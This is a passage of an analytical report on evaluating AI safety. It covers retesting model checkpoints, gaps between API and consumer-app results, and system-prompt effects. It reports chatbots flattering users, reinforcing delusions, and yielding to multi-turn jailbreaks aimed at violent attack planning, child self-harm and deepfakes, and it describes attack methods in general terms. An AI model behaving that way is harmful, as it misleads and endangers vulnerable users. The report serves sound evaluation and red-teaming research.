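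OpenAI tested Astra with both replayed and fresh attacks. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models, which OpenAI acknowledges is partly why those models score lower. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data, but those prompts too were written against earlier models. In the other test, the attacker talks to Astra itself, reads its answers and changes its approach over several turns. Astra improved on its predecessors in both tests, and the second is better evidence that a new attacker would find it harder to break. The fixed set is still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned.

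o3-mini had the opposite problem. In January 2025, OpenAI put the near-final checkpoint into an online jailbreak contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Users' attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% for o1. The attacks were fresh, but OpenAI launched a different checkpoint at the end of the month. Replaying the successful prompts on the launched version would have revealed which of them still worked, but not whether the contestants could have found new ones.

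### When an old result can stand

A developer that wants to keep an early result can rerun part of the test on both checkpoints with everything else unchanged. That part should cover whatever the later training was most likely to change. For Opus 4 this meant obedience to harmful system prompts, and for a model trained late on tool use it would mean agent tasks. A lighter check is probably enough for multiple-choice knowledge tests. Jailbreak tests need some new attacks on the final checkpoint as well as the old prompts.

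Before it sees the results, the developer should decide how much change it will accept. Otherwise it can call almost any change small, as OpenAI did with o1-preview's late gains.

The size of that tolerance determines how many prompts the test needs. Suppose the attack success rate was 5% on the early checkpoint and the developer wants to detect a rise to 8%. If it uses a separate random sample of prompts for each checkpoint, the number of attempts needed on each is approximately:

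n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many attempts.

A smaller test, with 200 prompts per checkpoint, would miss a real rise from 5% to 8% about three times in four. The developer would expect ten successful attacks on the early version and 16 on the final one. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with no change.

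Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are stronger than others and affect both scores. If 3% of prompts break both checkpoints, 2% break only the early one, and 5% break only the final one, about 610 prompts are enough.

A test that doesn't detect a rise may have missed one, so to keep an old result, the developer needs evidence that any increase is smaller than its tolerance. If the true rate is 5% on both checkpoints and the tolerance is three percentage points, separate samples of about 650 attempts per checkpoint give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than three points with 95% confidence.

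All these figures assume independent attempts, but 20 rewordings of one jailbreak provide much less information than 20 different jailbreaks. Some published tests are far too small for this purpose. The standard set in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini card had only 30 prompts about extremist propaganda, so one answer moved the score by more than three points. Larger samples are practical when software runs the test. Apollo reported 10,000 baseline runs and 20,000 control runs of one Astra scenario, despite having only three days.

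The developer should repeat all the tests if the partial rerun exceeds the tolerance, if later training targeted the behavior in question, or if the old score was already close to a level that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a similar but looser rule for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. A rule for new checkpoints could work the same way but replace some of the judgment with a numerical tolerance.

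The companies' safety frameworks, at least as summarized in their system cards, focus on whether a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy required comprehensive testing of frontier models before release, covering weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. The summary doesn't specify which checkpoint to test or how much additional training makes retesting necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links safeguards to capability thresholds. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so the framework required safeguards even for internal use.

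With a threshold of this kind, the score's distance from it can help set how much change between checkpoints to tolerate. On one biology test, Astra had to predict how well engineered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It scored 0.528, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600. If that score had come from an early checkpoint, OpenAI could reasonably have kept it as long as a rerun showed that late training changed it by much less than 0.07. These summaries include no comparable threshold for ordinary refusal and jailbreak scores, so each developer has to choose its own tolerance for them.

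## Do the API and the consumer product give the same safety results?

The API and the consumer product often give different safety results, and neither is safer in every case. Researchers mostly test models through the API because a program can send it thousands of prompts at little cost. Testing an app means automating a browser or pasting in messages by hand. But most people talk to a chatbot through the app, so an API score is useful to them only if the app behaves similarly.

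Researchers can check this with a paired comparison, sending the same prompts through the API and the consumer app and scoring the answers the same way. Four studies have done this with safety-related measures and a fifth with health questions, and all five found differences. None of the testers could be sure that the same checkpoint answered in both cases, because companies don't generally reveal which checkpoint produces each reply in the app.

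### Sycophancy, bias and delusion

The largest comparison is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. The researchers ran every prompt five times through the API and five times through the app. Their software waited until all the API and app sessions were ready, then submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to fall between the API and app runs. They turned off memory and tools. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they added a request not to use it in both the API and the app.

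The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the consumer product on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. It scored higher in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and lower in seven. After a correction for the number of tests, 42 of the differences were statistically significant, and 40 of those favored the API.

Most of the nine benchmarks measure capabilities such as arithmetic, school science and common sense. Two bear more directly on safety. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different social groups. The other measures sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post is paired with a rewritten version in which the poster is at fault. A model that tells both posters they did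 nothing wrong is siding with whoever is asking. The score is the share of 100 pairs in which the model avoided siding with both posters.

| System | BBQ, API | BBQ, app | Sycophancy test, API | Sycophancy test, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 93.1% | 77.0% | 66.2% |
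| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 79.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 91.0% | 85.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 78.8% |

Higher is better in every column. The 28.4-point sycophancy gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 is the largest in the study. Haiku sided with both posters in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. Across all seven systems, the gap averaged about 12 points on sycophancy and about 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks, so the headline figure of 3.4 understates the problem for sycophancy and slightly overstates it for the rest. GPT-5.3 Instant was the exception, as it was less biased in the app and its sycophancy scores did not differ significantly between the app and the API.

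Small gaps can change which system comes out ahead. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking does better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on every benchmark, once through the API and once in the app, and found an average correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.11 on a test of academic knowledge where all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a harder test of factual knowledge where they ranged from 12% to 63%.

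The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the apps. A tester who uses an app therefore needs more repeats to get an equally precise score.

None of the nine benchmarks includes requests for prohibited content, so the study can't show whether the API or the app refuses harmful requests more often. It also covers only short exchanges, while some of the worst reported harms from chatbots developed over long conversations in which the model gradually reinforced a user's delusions.

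*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with ChatGPT using 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and access path. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was becoming manic, exploring a conspiracy theory or developing a strange idea about science. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded each reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

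| Model and path | Harmful behaviors | Helpful behaviors | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. The difference in harmful behaviors was 5.3, and the reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.2. GPT-5 looked slightly worse in the app, but the difference was 0.3, with an interval of about −1.2 to 1.8, so there may be no difference. GPT-5 also showed more helpful behaviors through the API. That difference was larger, at 1.8, but its interval also just includes zero.

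The gap between the API and ChatGPT versions of GPT-4o shrank as conversations went on. The API version reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation from the first replies. The ChatGPT version started more carefully but became worse, and after about 15 turns the two were similar. A test that stopped after five turns would have made ChatGPT look much safer than the API, although most of that difference would have disappeared in a longer conversation.

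The graders often disagreed. The correlation between their scores for individual replies was 0.41 overall and only 0.09 for harmful advice. They agreed most on suggestions to seek help (0.68), which is also where GPT-4o's two paths differ most in relative terms. The main pattern was the same with either grader's scores or GPT-5's. However, the graders were the same assistants who pasted the messages into ChatGPT, so they knew which replies came from the app.

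### Refusals and jailbreaks

A company has reason to make its public app stricter than its API, since children and vulnerable people use the app and journalists take screenshots of it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one week of October 2025, they used both the app and the API to send each model 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects such as violence and drugs. Judges then compared the answers in pairs and chose the more "moderated" one, meaning the one that refused, redirected, left out more detail or added more warnings.

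| Judge | Gemini: API stricter | Gemini: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

All three judges rated the web version stricter more often, but mostly by too small a margin to be convincing. For the remaining statements, they found no difference. If the two paths were equally strict, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about 12% of the time, and at least as uneven as its 18 to 13 nearly half the time. The human split is even weaker. Only Claude's judgments differ clearly from chance, and they matched the humans' on just 14 of the 100 ChatGPT pairs. The judge models also received a label for each answer and had to give the label of the stricter one. If those labels named the source, the prompt revealed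 which answer came from the web.

The researchers also used a classifier that rates each answer separately. Across both products, it counted 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, which seems to support the researchers' conclusion, but only ChatGPT followed this pattern. For ChatGPT, the classifier flagged 86% of web answers and 26% of API answers. For Gemini, it flagged 78% of web answers and 89% of API answers, so its API was stricter.

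Part of the difference may also come from the test setup. The researchers told the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. They sent this instruction as the system prompt through the API, but on the web they had to paste it into the user's message, below whatever system prompt the company had already supplied. OpenAI's models give system messages priority, so the same instruction could have pushed the API version harder toward answering. A cleaner test would put the instruction in the user's message in both cases, or leave it out.

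Differences in answer length also make the results harder to interpret. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter. A judge who counts both warnings and missing detail as moderation can mark down a long answer for its warnings and a short one for what it omits.

Steel and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could get prohibited content. In May and June 2026, an attacking model began each conversation with an innocent topic and worked toward a harmful goal over up to 20 turns. It pursued ten goals, such as planning a violent attack or encouraging a child to self-harm, in both English and French. Three valid runs for each goal in each language gave 60 runs per path. The brackets show rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if all 60 runs were independent.

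| Product | Attack success rate, API | Attack success rate, app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% (49–73%) | 38% (27–51%) |
| Gemini | 62% (49–73%) | 67% (54–77%) |
| Claude | 2% (0–9%) | 7% (3–16%) |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% (2–14%) |

The attacks succeeded 37 times on ChatGPT's API and 23 times in its app. The interval for that difference is about 6 to 41 percentage points, so the app was probably harder to break, but it's unclear by how much. For Gemini and Claude, the app did slightly worse than the API, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Meta AI's app was among the hardest to break because a safety classifier blocked most conversations, often at the harmless opening message. Meta AI has no API result to compare, so there is no way to tell how the model would have done without the classifier.

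These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 60 runs are three repeats each of 20 combinations of goal and language. If the runs carry only as much information as 30 separate attacks, the interval for ChatGPT's difference widens to about −1 to 48 points. Using the same goals on both paths offsets some of this widening.

ChatGPT was also not safer in the app for every kind of harm. Requests for help making sexual deepfakes of real people succeeded in all six API runs and all six app runs. Bullying attacks succeeded in all six API runs and four of six app runs. Most of the difference came from attacks involving self-harm, hatred, violence and terrorism, which succeeded in 25 of 48 API runs and 13 of 48 app runs.

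### Can API settings reproduce the product?

If visible settings caused these gaps, testers could copy the app's settings and go on using the API. Wang and colleagues tried this, starting with the system prompt. For five of their systems, the text of the app's system prompt had circulated publicly. They put it in front of each API request and repeated all nine benchmarks. The average absolute gap, which ignores which path scored higher, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (Averaging the 45 rounded gaps that they list gives lower figures, 3.8 without the prompt and 4.2 with it. They may have averaged over individual questions instead. By either method, the gap did not close.)

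The prompts changed some scores a lot, but they didn't reliably bring them closer to the app's scores. This was clearest in the sycophancy test.

| System | API | API with the app's public prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
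| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

With the public system prompts added, only GPT-5.4 Thinking's API score came close to its app score. The prompt made Opus less sycophantic, although its app is more sycophantic than the API. It made Gemini far more sycophantic than its own app. The public prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could work differently. Adding the prompts also reduced how often repeated API answers agreed, from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. A long system prompt may explain much of the app's greater inconsistency, but not its lower scores.

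The researchers next varied temperature and top-p, which control how randomly a model chooses each word. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark they tried, and the largest change was 1.6 points. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one combination, GPT-5.4 on a sentence-completion test, where scores varied by 2.2 points.

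They ran these two checks on four models and only two benchmarks, BBQ and the sentence-completion test. They did not include the sycophancy test, which had the largest gaps, so reasoning could still matter there. Their main results give some reason to suspect that it does. Through the API, Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same on sycophancy at low and high reasoning (85.8% and 86.6%), but in the app it scored 66.8% in Fast mode and 78.8% in Thinking mode. This may be because the app's Fast mode reasons less than the API's low setting, which the researchers had chosen as its closest match.

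A tester therefore can't yet reproduce the app's results through the API by copying the publicly known settings. The remaining differences could be in the current system prompt, filters, how the company runs the model on its servers, or the model itself.

### Which model was answering?

All these studies matched API models to app models by name. Wang and colleagues relied on the developers' documentation and the model names shown in the apps, and they call their uncertainty about checkpoints a central limitation. They did check whether different accounts were getting different models. On BBQ, three accounts with each provider gave similar scores, with the widest spread on ChatGPT, from 90.7% to 93.9%. But Claude Sonnet scored about 84% in the app on all three accounts in this check, nine points below its 93.1% in the main test. The researchers give no reason for the drop, which is about six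 times as large as Sonnet's gap between the API and the app.

An API name can also refer to different models over time. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through an endpoint (an address for API requests) called gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI describes as pointing to the GPT-5 version that ChatGPT currently uses. They compared their results from early October 2025 with those from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that had tested the same endpoint in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's release. They took their 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, and GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin in October.

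GPT-4o's results through the API barely changed over the same two months. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model behind the GPT-5 endpoint. The August endpoint would have looked much more dangerous than the ChatGPT app did in the researchers' tests, while the October endpoint looked slightly safer.

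The app can switch models too. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does the same. If ChatGPT switched models during their tests, GPT-5 wrote some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o. That would fit the app's scores, which lie between the API scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5. It doesn't easily explain why the app's advantage over the API disappeared late in the conversations, when the simulated user was often in a worse state.

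In the jailbreak tests, the API and the consumer products certainly ran different models in many cases. Steel and colleagues sent their API attacks to GPT-5.3-chat, but their free ChatGPT account got GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, 93% of the time and the stronger GPT-5.5 the other 7%. Some conversations began with GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through. The Gemini app used the same model as their API test 60% of the time and a lighter one for the rest. Claude was the only product they tested with the same named model, Haiku 4.5, as in the API.

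A single model update can greatly change test results for particular harms. When Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during the audit, Steel and colleagues repeated all their API attacks on it. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and successful bullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. If an app runs a slightly older or lighter model than the API, its results could differ this much from the API's even without an extra filter.

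A weaker model can also look safer without refusing more often, because a vague answer doesn't count as a successful attack under this audit's grading rule.

Resellers are another source of uncertainty. Both Kirgis and colleagues and Steel and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, which may pass a request to the developer's own servers or to another company that hosts the model. A different host could apply different filters or run the model differently, which could explain part of any gap between OpenRouter and the app. Steel and colleagues defend their choice by saying that many third-party apps reach models through such resellers. That is a good reason to test models through a reseller, but it doesn't help isolate what ChatGPT adds to the model. Sending some of the same attacks through OpenAI's own API on the same day would show whether the reseller made a difference.

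### One gap, two possible causes

Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether ChatGPT's lower attack success rate in the app came from the product's protections or from the smaller model. The product layer is everything that ChatGPT adds around the model, such as its system prompt and filters. For simplicity, suppose that the API has no such layer, that the reseller makes no difference, and that GPT-5.3-mini answered every message in the app. Each model could then be tested with or without the product layer, which gives four combinations. The audit measured two of them: GPT-5.3-chat without the layer and GPT-5.3-mini with it.

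| Model | Product layer off | Product layer on |
|---|---|---|
| A (GPT-5.3-chat) | 62%, measured | Unknown |
| B (GPT-5.3-mini) | Unknown | 38%, measured |

Many pairs of numbers could fill the empty cells. In the next table, every figure except the 62% and the 38% is invented.

| What might be true | A, layer off | A, layer on | B, layer off | B, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer explains the whole gap | 62% | 38% | 62% | 38% |
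| The model explains the whole gap | 62% | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| The layer makes up for a weaker model | 62% | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| The layer undoes part of a safer model's advantage | 62% | 80% | 20% | 38% |

All four rows fit the audit equally well, but their consequences are very different. In the first, ChatGPT's protections work and OpenAI deserves credit for them. In the second, the protections do nothing against these attacks, and users lose the benefit when ChatGPT moves them to model A. In the third, an app that another company builds on model B without extra protection would fail three times in four. In the fourth, OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer by removing something from it.

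In algebraic terms, the total change is the sum of two steps, first from A to B with the layer off, and then from layer off to layer on for B:

38 − 62 = (B off − 62) + (38 − B off)

The unknown value cancels out, so the two measured rates place no limit on how much each step contributed. Measuring model B without the product layer would show the contribution of each. If that rate were 75%, for example, changing the model would have added 13 points and the layer would have removed 37.

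Testers also need the fourth combination, because the layer might affect the two models differently. For example, a filter that looks for detailed instructions would have little to block if model B never writes any. A tester may be able to test this combination with a paid account. That same spring, Wang and colleagues selected GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and matched it to an API model also named GPT-5.3-chat. A paid account might still have different settings from the free one in the audit.

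A complete two-by-two test also needs more runs. With 60 runs in each cell and success rates like these, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points for the layer's effect on one model and about 25 points for the difference between its effects on the two models. Sixty runs per cell are enough to distinguish the third row from the fourth, but a ten-point reduction from the layer could easily go undetected.

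### Which path is safer?

How the app compares with the API depends on the behavior and the model. Six of the seven systems that Wang and colleagues tested were more sycophantic in the app, but GPT-4o reinforced delusions less there. ChatGPT was harder to jailbreak in the app than through the API, but Gemini was not. Even among ChatGPT models, GPT-5.3 Instant looked less biased in the app, while GPT-5.4 Thinking looked more biased.

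Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found similar reversals in answers to health questions. In April 2026, they sent 50 real patient questions to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, three times each through ChatGPT and three times each through the API. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 76% of answers through ChatGPT and 54% through the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. Whether ChatGPT or the API gave more readable answers also depended on the model. The researchers used OpenAI's API directly, so a reseller can't explain these differences.

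The medical content varied much less. For GPT-5.3, two answers from different paths shared 61.5% of the medical concepts they added to the question, compared with 65.3% for two answers from the same path. The change of direction can't be attributed to the model version alone, because the GPT-5.4 tests also used extended reasoning and web search.

The direction probably varies because parts of a consumer product can have opposite effects. A filter that blocks instructions for violence makes the app safer, but telling the model to be warm and agreeable could make it more sycophantic. A cheaper model could change the results either way. No fixed correction, such as subtracting a few points from every API score, would therefore reliably predict the app's score. For sycophancy, such a correction would have been about right for GPT-5.4 Thinking (nine points), far too small for Claude Haiku 4.5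 and in the wrong direction for GPT-5.3 Instant.

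## How much does a system prompt change the score?

An outside tester who uses the API can send the same requests to the same model with and without a system prompt, changing nothing else. This isolates the prompt's effect better than comparing an API with an app. In published tests, the effect ranges from almost nothing to 87 percentage points, depending on the model, the wording of the prompt and what the score measures.

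### How a model ranks its instructions

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text, with labels that mark who wrote each part. Developers train models to prioritize instructions under some labels over others when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out five levels of authority.

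| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec only | Don't help anyone build a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a message | Extra rules for users under 18 |
| Developer | The company or person using the API | Answer only questions about algebra |
| User | The person typing | Write me a poem |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing, unless asked to talk like a pirate |

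Suppose a developer's prompt tells a homework helper to answer only questions about algebra, and a student asks for a poem. The model should decline, because the developer outranks the user. If the developer sends no prompt, the same model should write the poem. The model should refuse to help with a bomb in either case, because no prompt can override a root rule.

A system prompt can raise a safety score by restating a rule that the model has learned imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give a user's unsafe request more weight than the system prompt that forbids it. If training worked perfectly, a system prompt would change the score on off-topic requests but barely affect the score on dangerous ones.

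On OpenAI's API, a request with an empty prompt may still contain instructions. Customers write "developer messages", but only OpenAI writes "system messages", and it can add one to a request without the customer knowing. Whether or not it does, the test doesn't measure how ChatGPT behaves, or how an app behaves when its developer has written instructions. Anyone building an app for a particular job would probably write some, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that the app's users can't inspect or change them.

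### SPLX's test of GPT-5

On August 8, 2025, the day after GPT-5's release, the security company SPLX published the results of more than 1,000 attacks on the model. *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) compares three configurations: no system prompt, a basic safety prompt, and a "hardened" prompt that SPLX's software produced. SPLX also ran the same tests on GPT-4o. Higher scores are better.

| Model and prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
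|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5, SPLX's | 55 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 82.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52.4 | 94.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o, SPLX's | 97 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

Security covers jailbreaks, access to sensitive data and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. Safety covers harmful content and misuse. Business alignment covers whether the model refuses tasks outside its domain, avoids promoting competitors and keeps company information private. GPT-5 scored 100 with either prompt in the fourth category, which covers hallucinations and trustworthiness.

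The business-alignment scores without a prompt reveal little about either model, because the model has no information about which tasks are outside its domain or which companies are competitors. Even when a prompt defines a domain, the prompt's length can affect the score. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate for off-topic requests reworded to look relevant rose from 2.5% to 23.5% as the researchers added more of the system prompt.

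The security scores are harder to explain. The basic prompt raised GPT-5's score by 41 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 30. GPT-4o's score may have fallen because a system prompt gives an attacker confidential instructions to steal. That wouldn't explain why GPT-5 scored only 2.3 without a prompt.

The overall score also depends heavily on how SPLX combined the categories. Compared with the basic prompt, SPLX's own prompt raised GPT-5's security score by 12.1 points and its business-alignment score by 24.3, left the hallucination score at 100 and lowered the safety score by 5.6. Yet the overall score fell from 57 to 55. If it is a weighted average of these categories, the weights must satisfy:

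5.6 × safety weight > 12.1 × security weight + 24.3 × business weight

If security and business alignment had equal weights, safety would have to count more than six times as much as either. The post doesn't give the weights, the wording of the prompts or the number of attacks in each category.

For these reasons, SPLX's score of 11 is not comparable with a refusal figure from OpenAI, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 refused 11% of harmful requests. Asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, the jailbreak benchmark it had also used for o1 (*Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?*, 2025). SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, thought OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run tests that were "not industry relevant". SPLX and OpenAI used different attacks and scoring, and their configurations may also have differed.

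SPLX sells prompt hardening, automated attack testing and filters, so it benefits if customers believe that a bare model is unsafe. Its own prompt did slightly worse overall on GPT-5 than the basic one, yet SPLX claims in the post's summary that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". Comparing each model with and without a short safety prompt still provides useful evidence that such a prompt can make a large difference to harmful content. GPT-5's safety score rose by 44 points and GPT-4o's by 74.

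### How a generic prompt became ChatGPT's

SPLX describes the basic prompt in its methodology as "a minimal, generic safety instruction layer". Elsewhere in the post, it refers to OpenAI's "basic prompt layer" and "internal prompt layer", as if SPLX had tested instructions that OpenAI wrote. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quoted "internal prompt layer" without the description from the methodology.

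*AI Social Engineering*, an article on the United Nations University website, labels the basic prompt "standard ChatGPT safety" and reports that GPT-5 failed 43% of adversarial tests with OpenAI's default safety instructions enabled. According to SPLX's description of its method, none of the three configurations was ChatGPT, though a reader of the article would reasonably conclude that nearly half of SPLX's attacks had worked on it. Even a test with OpenAI's real prompt would not have shown how ChatGPT performs, because Wang and colleagues found that adding the apps' public system prompts to API requests did not reproduce the apps' scores.

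UNU also subtracted each overall score from 100 and called the result a failure rate, so a score of 11 became a failure rate of 89% on "security tests". It then described SPLX's hardened prompt as slightly worse than the standard one, although the hardened prompt scored 12 points better on security. UNU also reported that the model with basic protections failed 43% of business-alignment tests. In SPLX's table, 43 is the score, so if scores are pass rates, the model failed 57%.

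CyberScoop stayed closer to the original but attributed the lowest scores to the "default version" of GPT-5. That phrase fairly describes an API request with no system prompt, but for someone who opens ChatGPT, the default includes everything OpenAI adds.

### A teen-safety prompt on 18 chatbots

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, shows which failures a prompt can fix. It tested 18 chatbot configurations through APIs in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation, including its 106 starting scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria.

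The researchers ran the conversations once with no system prompt and once with a prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% without the prompt to 24.9% with it.

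Every chatbot improved, but by very different amounts. The table shows a selection, with overall rates calculated from the counts Mock and colleagues list for each risk area.

| Chatbot | Failures, no prompt | Failures, teen-safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% |
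| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.2% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% |

The reductions range from about four percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the least room to improve, to about 30 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They also change the ranking. Grok failed much more often than DeepSeek without the prompt but less often with it. A developer who planned to add such a prompt could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on scores measured without it.

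Each scenario branched into several versions in which the teenager behaved differently, such as accepting help in one and declining it in another. If a chatbot failed a criterion in any version, the researchers counted a failure for the whole scenario. The 14% figure for GPT-6.1 Sol therefore doesn't mean that it failed in 14% of conversations.

The prompt worked best where it gave a specific instruction. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots still mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, the same rate as without the prompt. With the prompt, they also failed the criterion against diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time. A model can avoid romance by following a clear rule, but recognizing a hint about suicide requires judgment that the prompt doesn't supply.

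Even where failures fell, answers were sometimes only partly adequate. On emotional dependence, the share of partly adequate responses rose from 42% to 67%, while full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%.

The prompt also helped the model keep some boundaries when the teenager resisted. When the teenager declined outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it. The prompt helped much less when the teenager kept pushing for a mental health diagnosis, which raised the failure rate by 11.8 points without it and by 9.9 points with it.

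The comparison can't separate the effect of knowing the user's age from the effect of the rules, because the prompt supplied both. It also doesn't show how safe the ChatGPT or Gemini app is for teenagers, because the researchers used simulated teenagers, API models and an approximation of a child-safety prompt. They wrote their own prompt because many real ones are proprietary.

### More refusals or better judgment?

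Researchers knew before GPT-5 that a system prompt could change a safety score. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models on 440 unsafe requests under several settings. The table shows how often each model complied, so a lower rate is safer.

| Model | No prompt | "Safe" prompt | "Helpful" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
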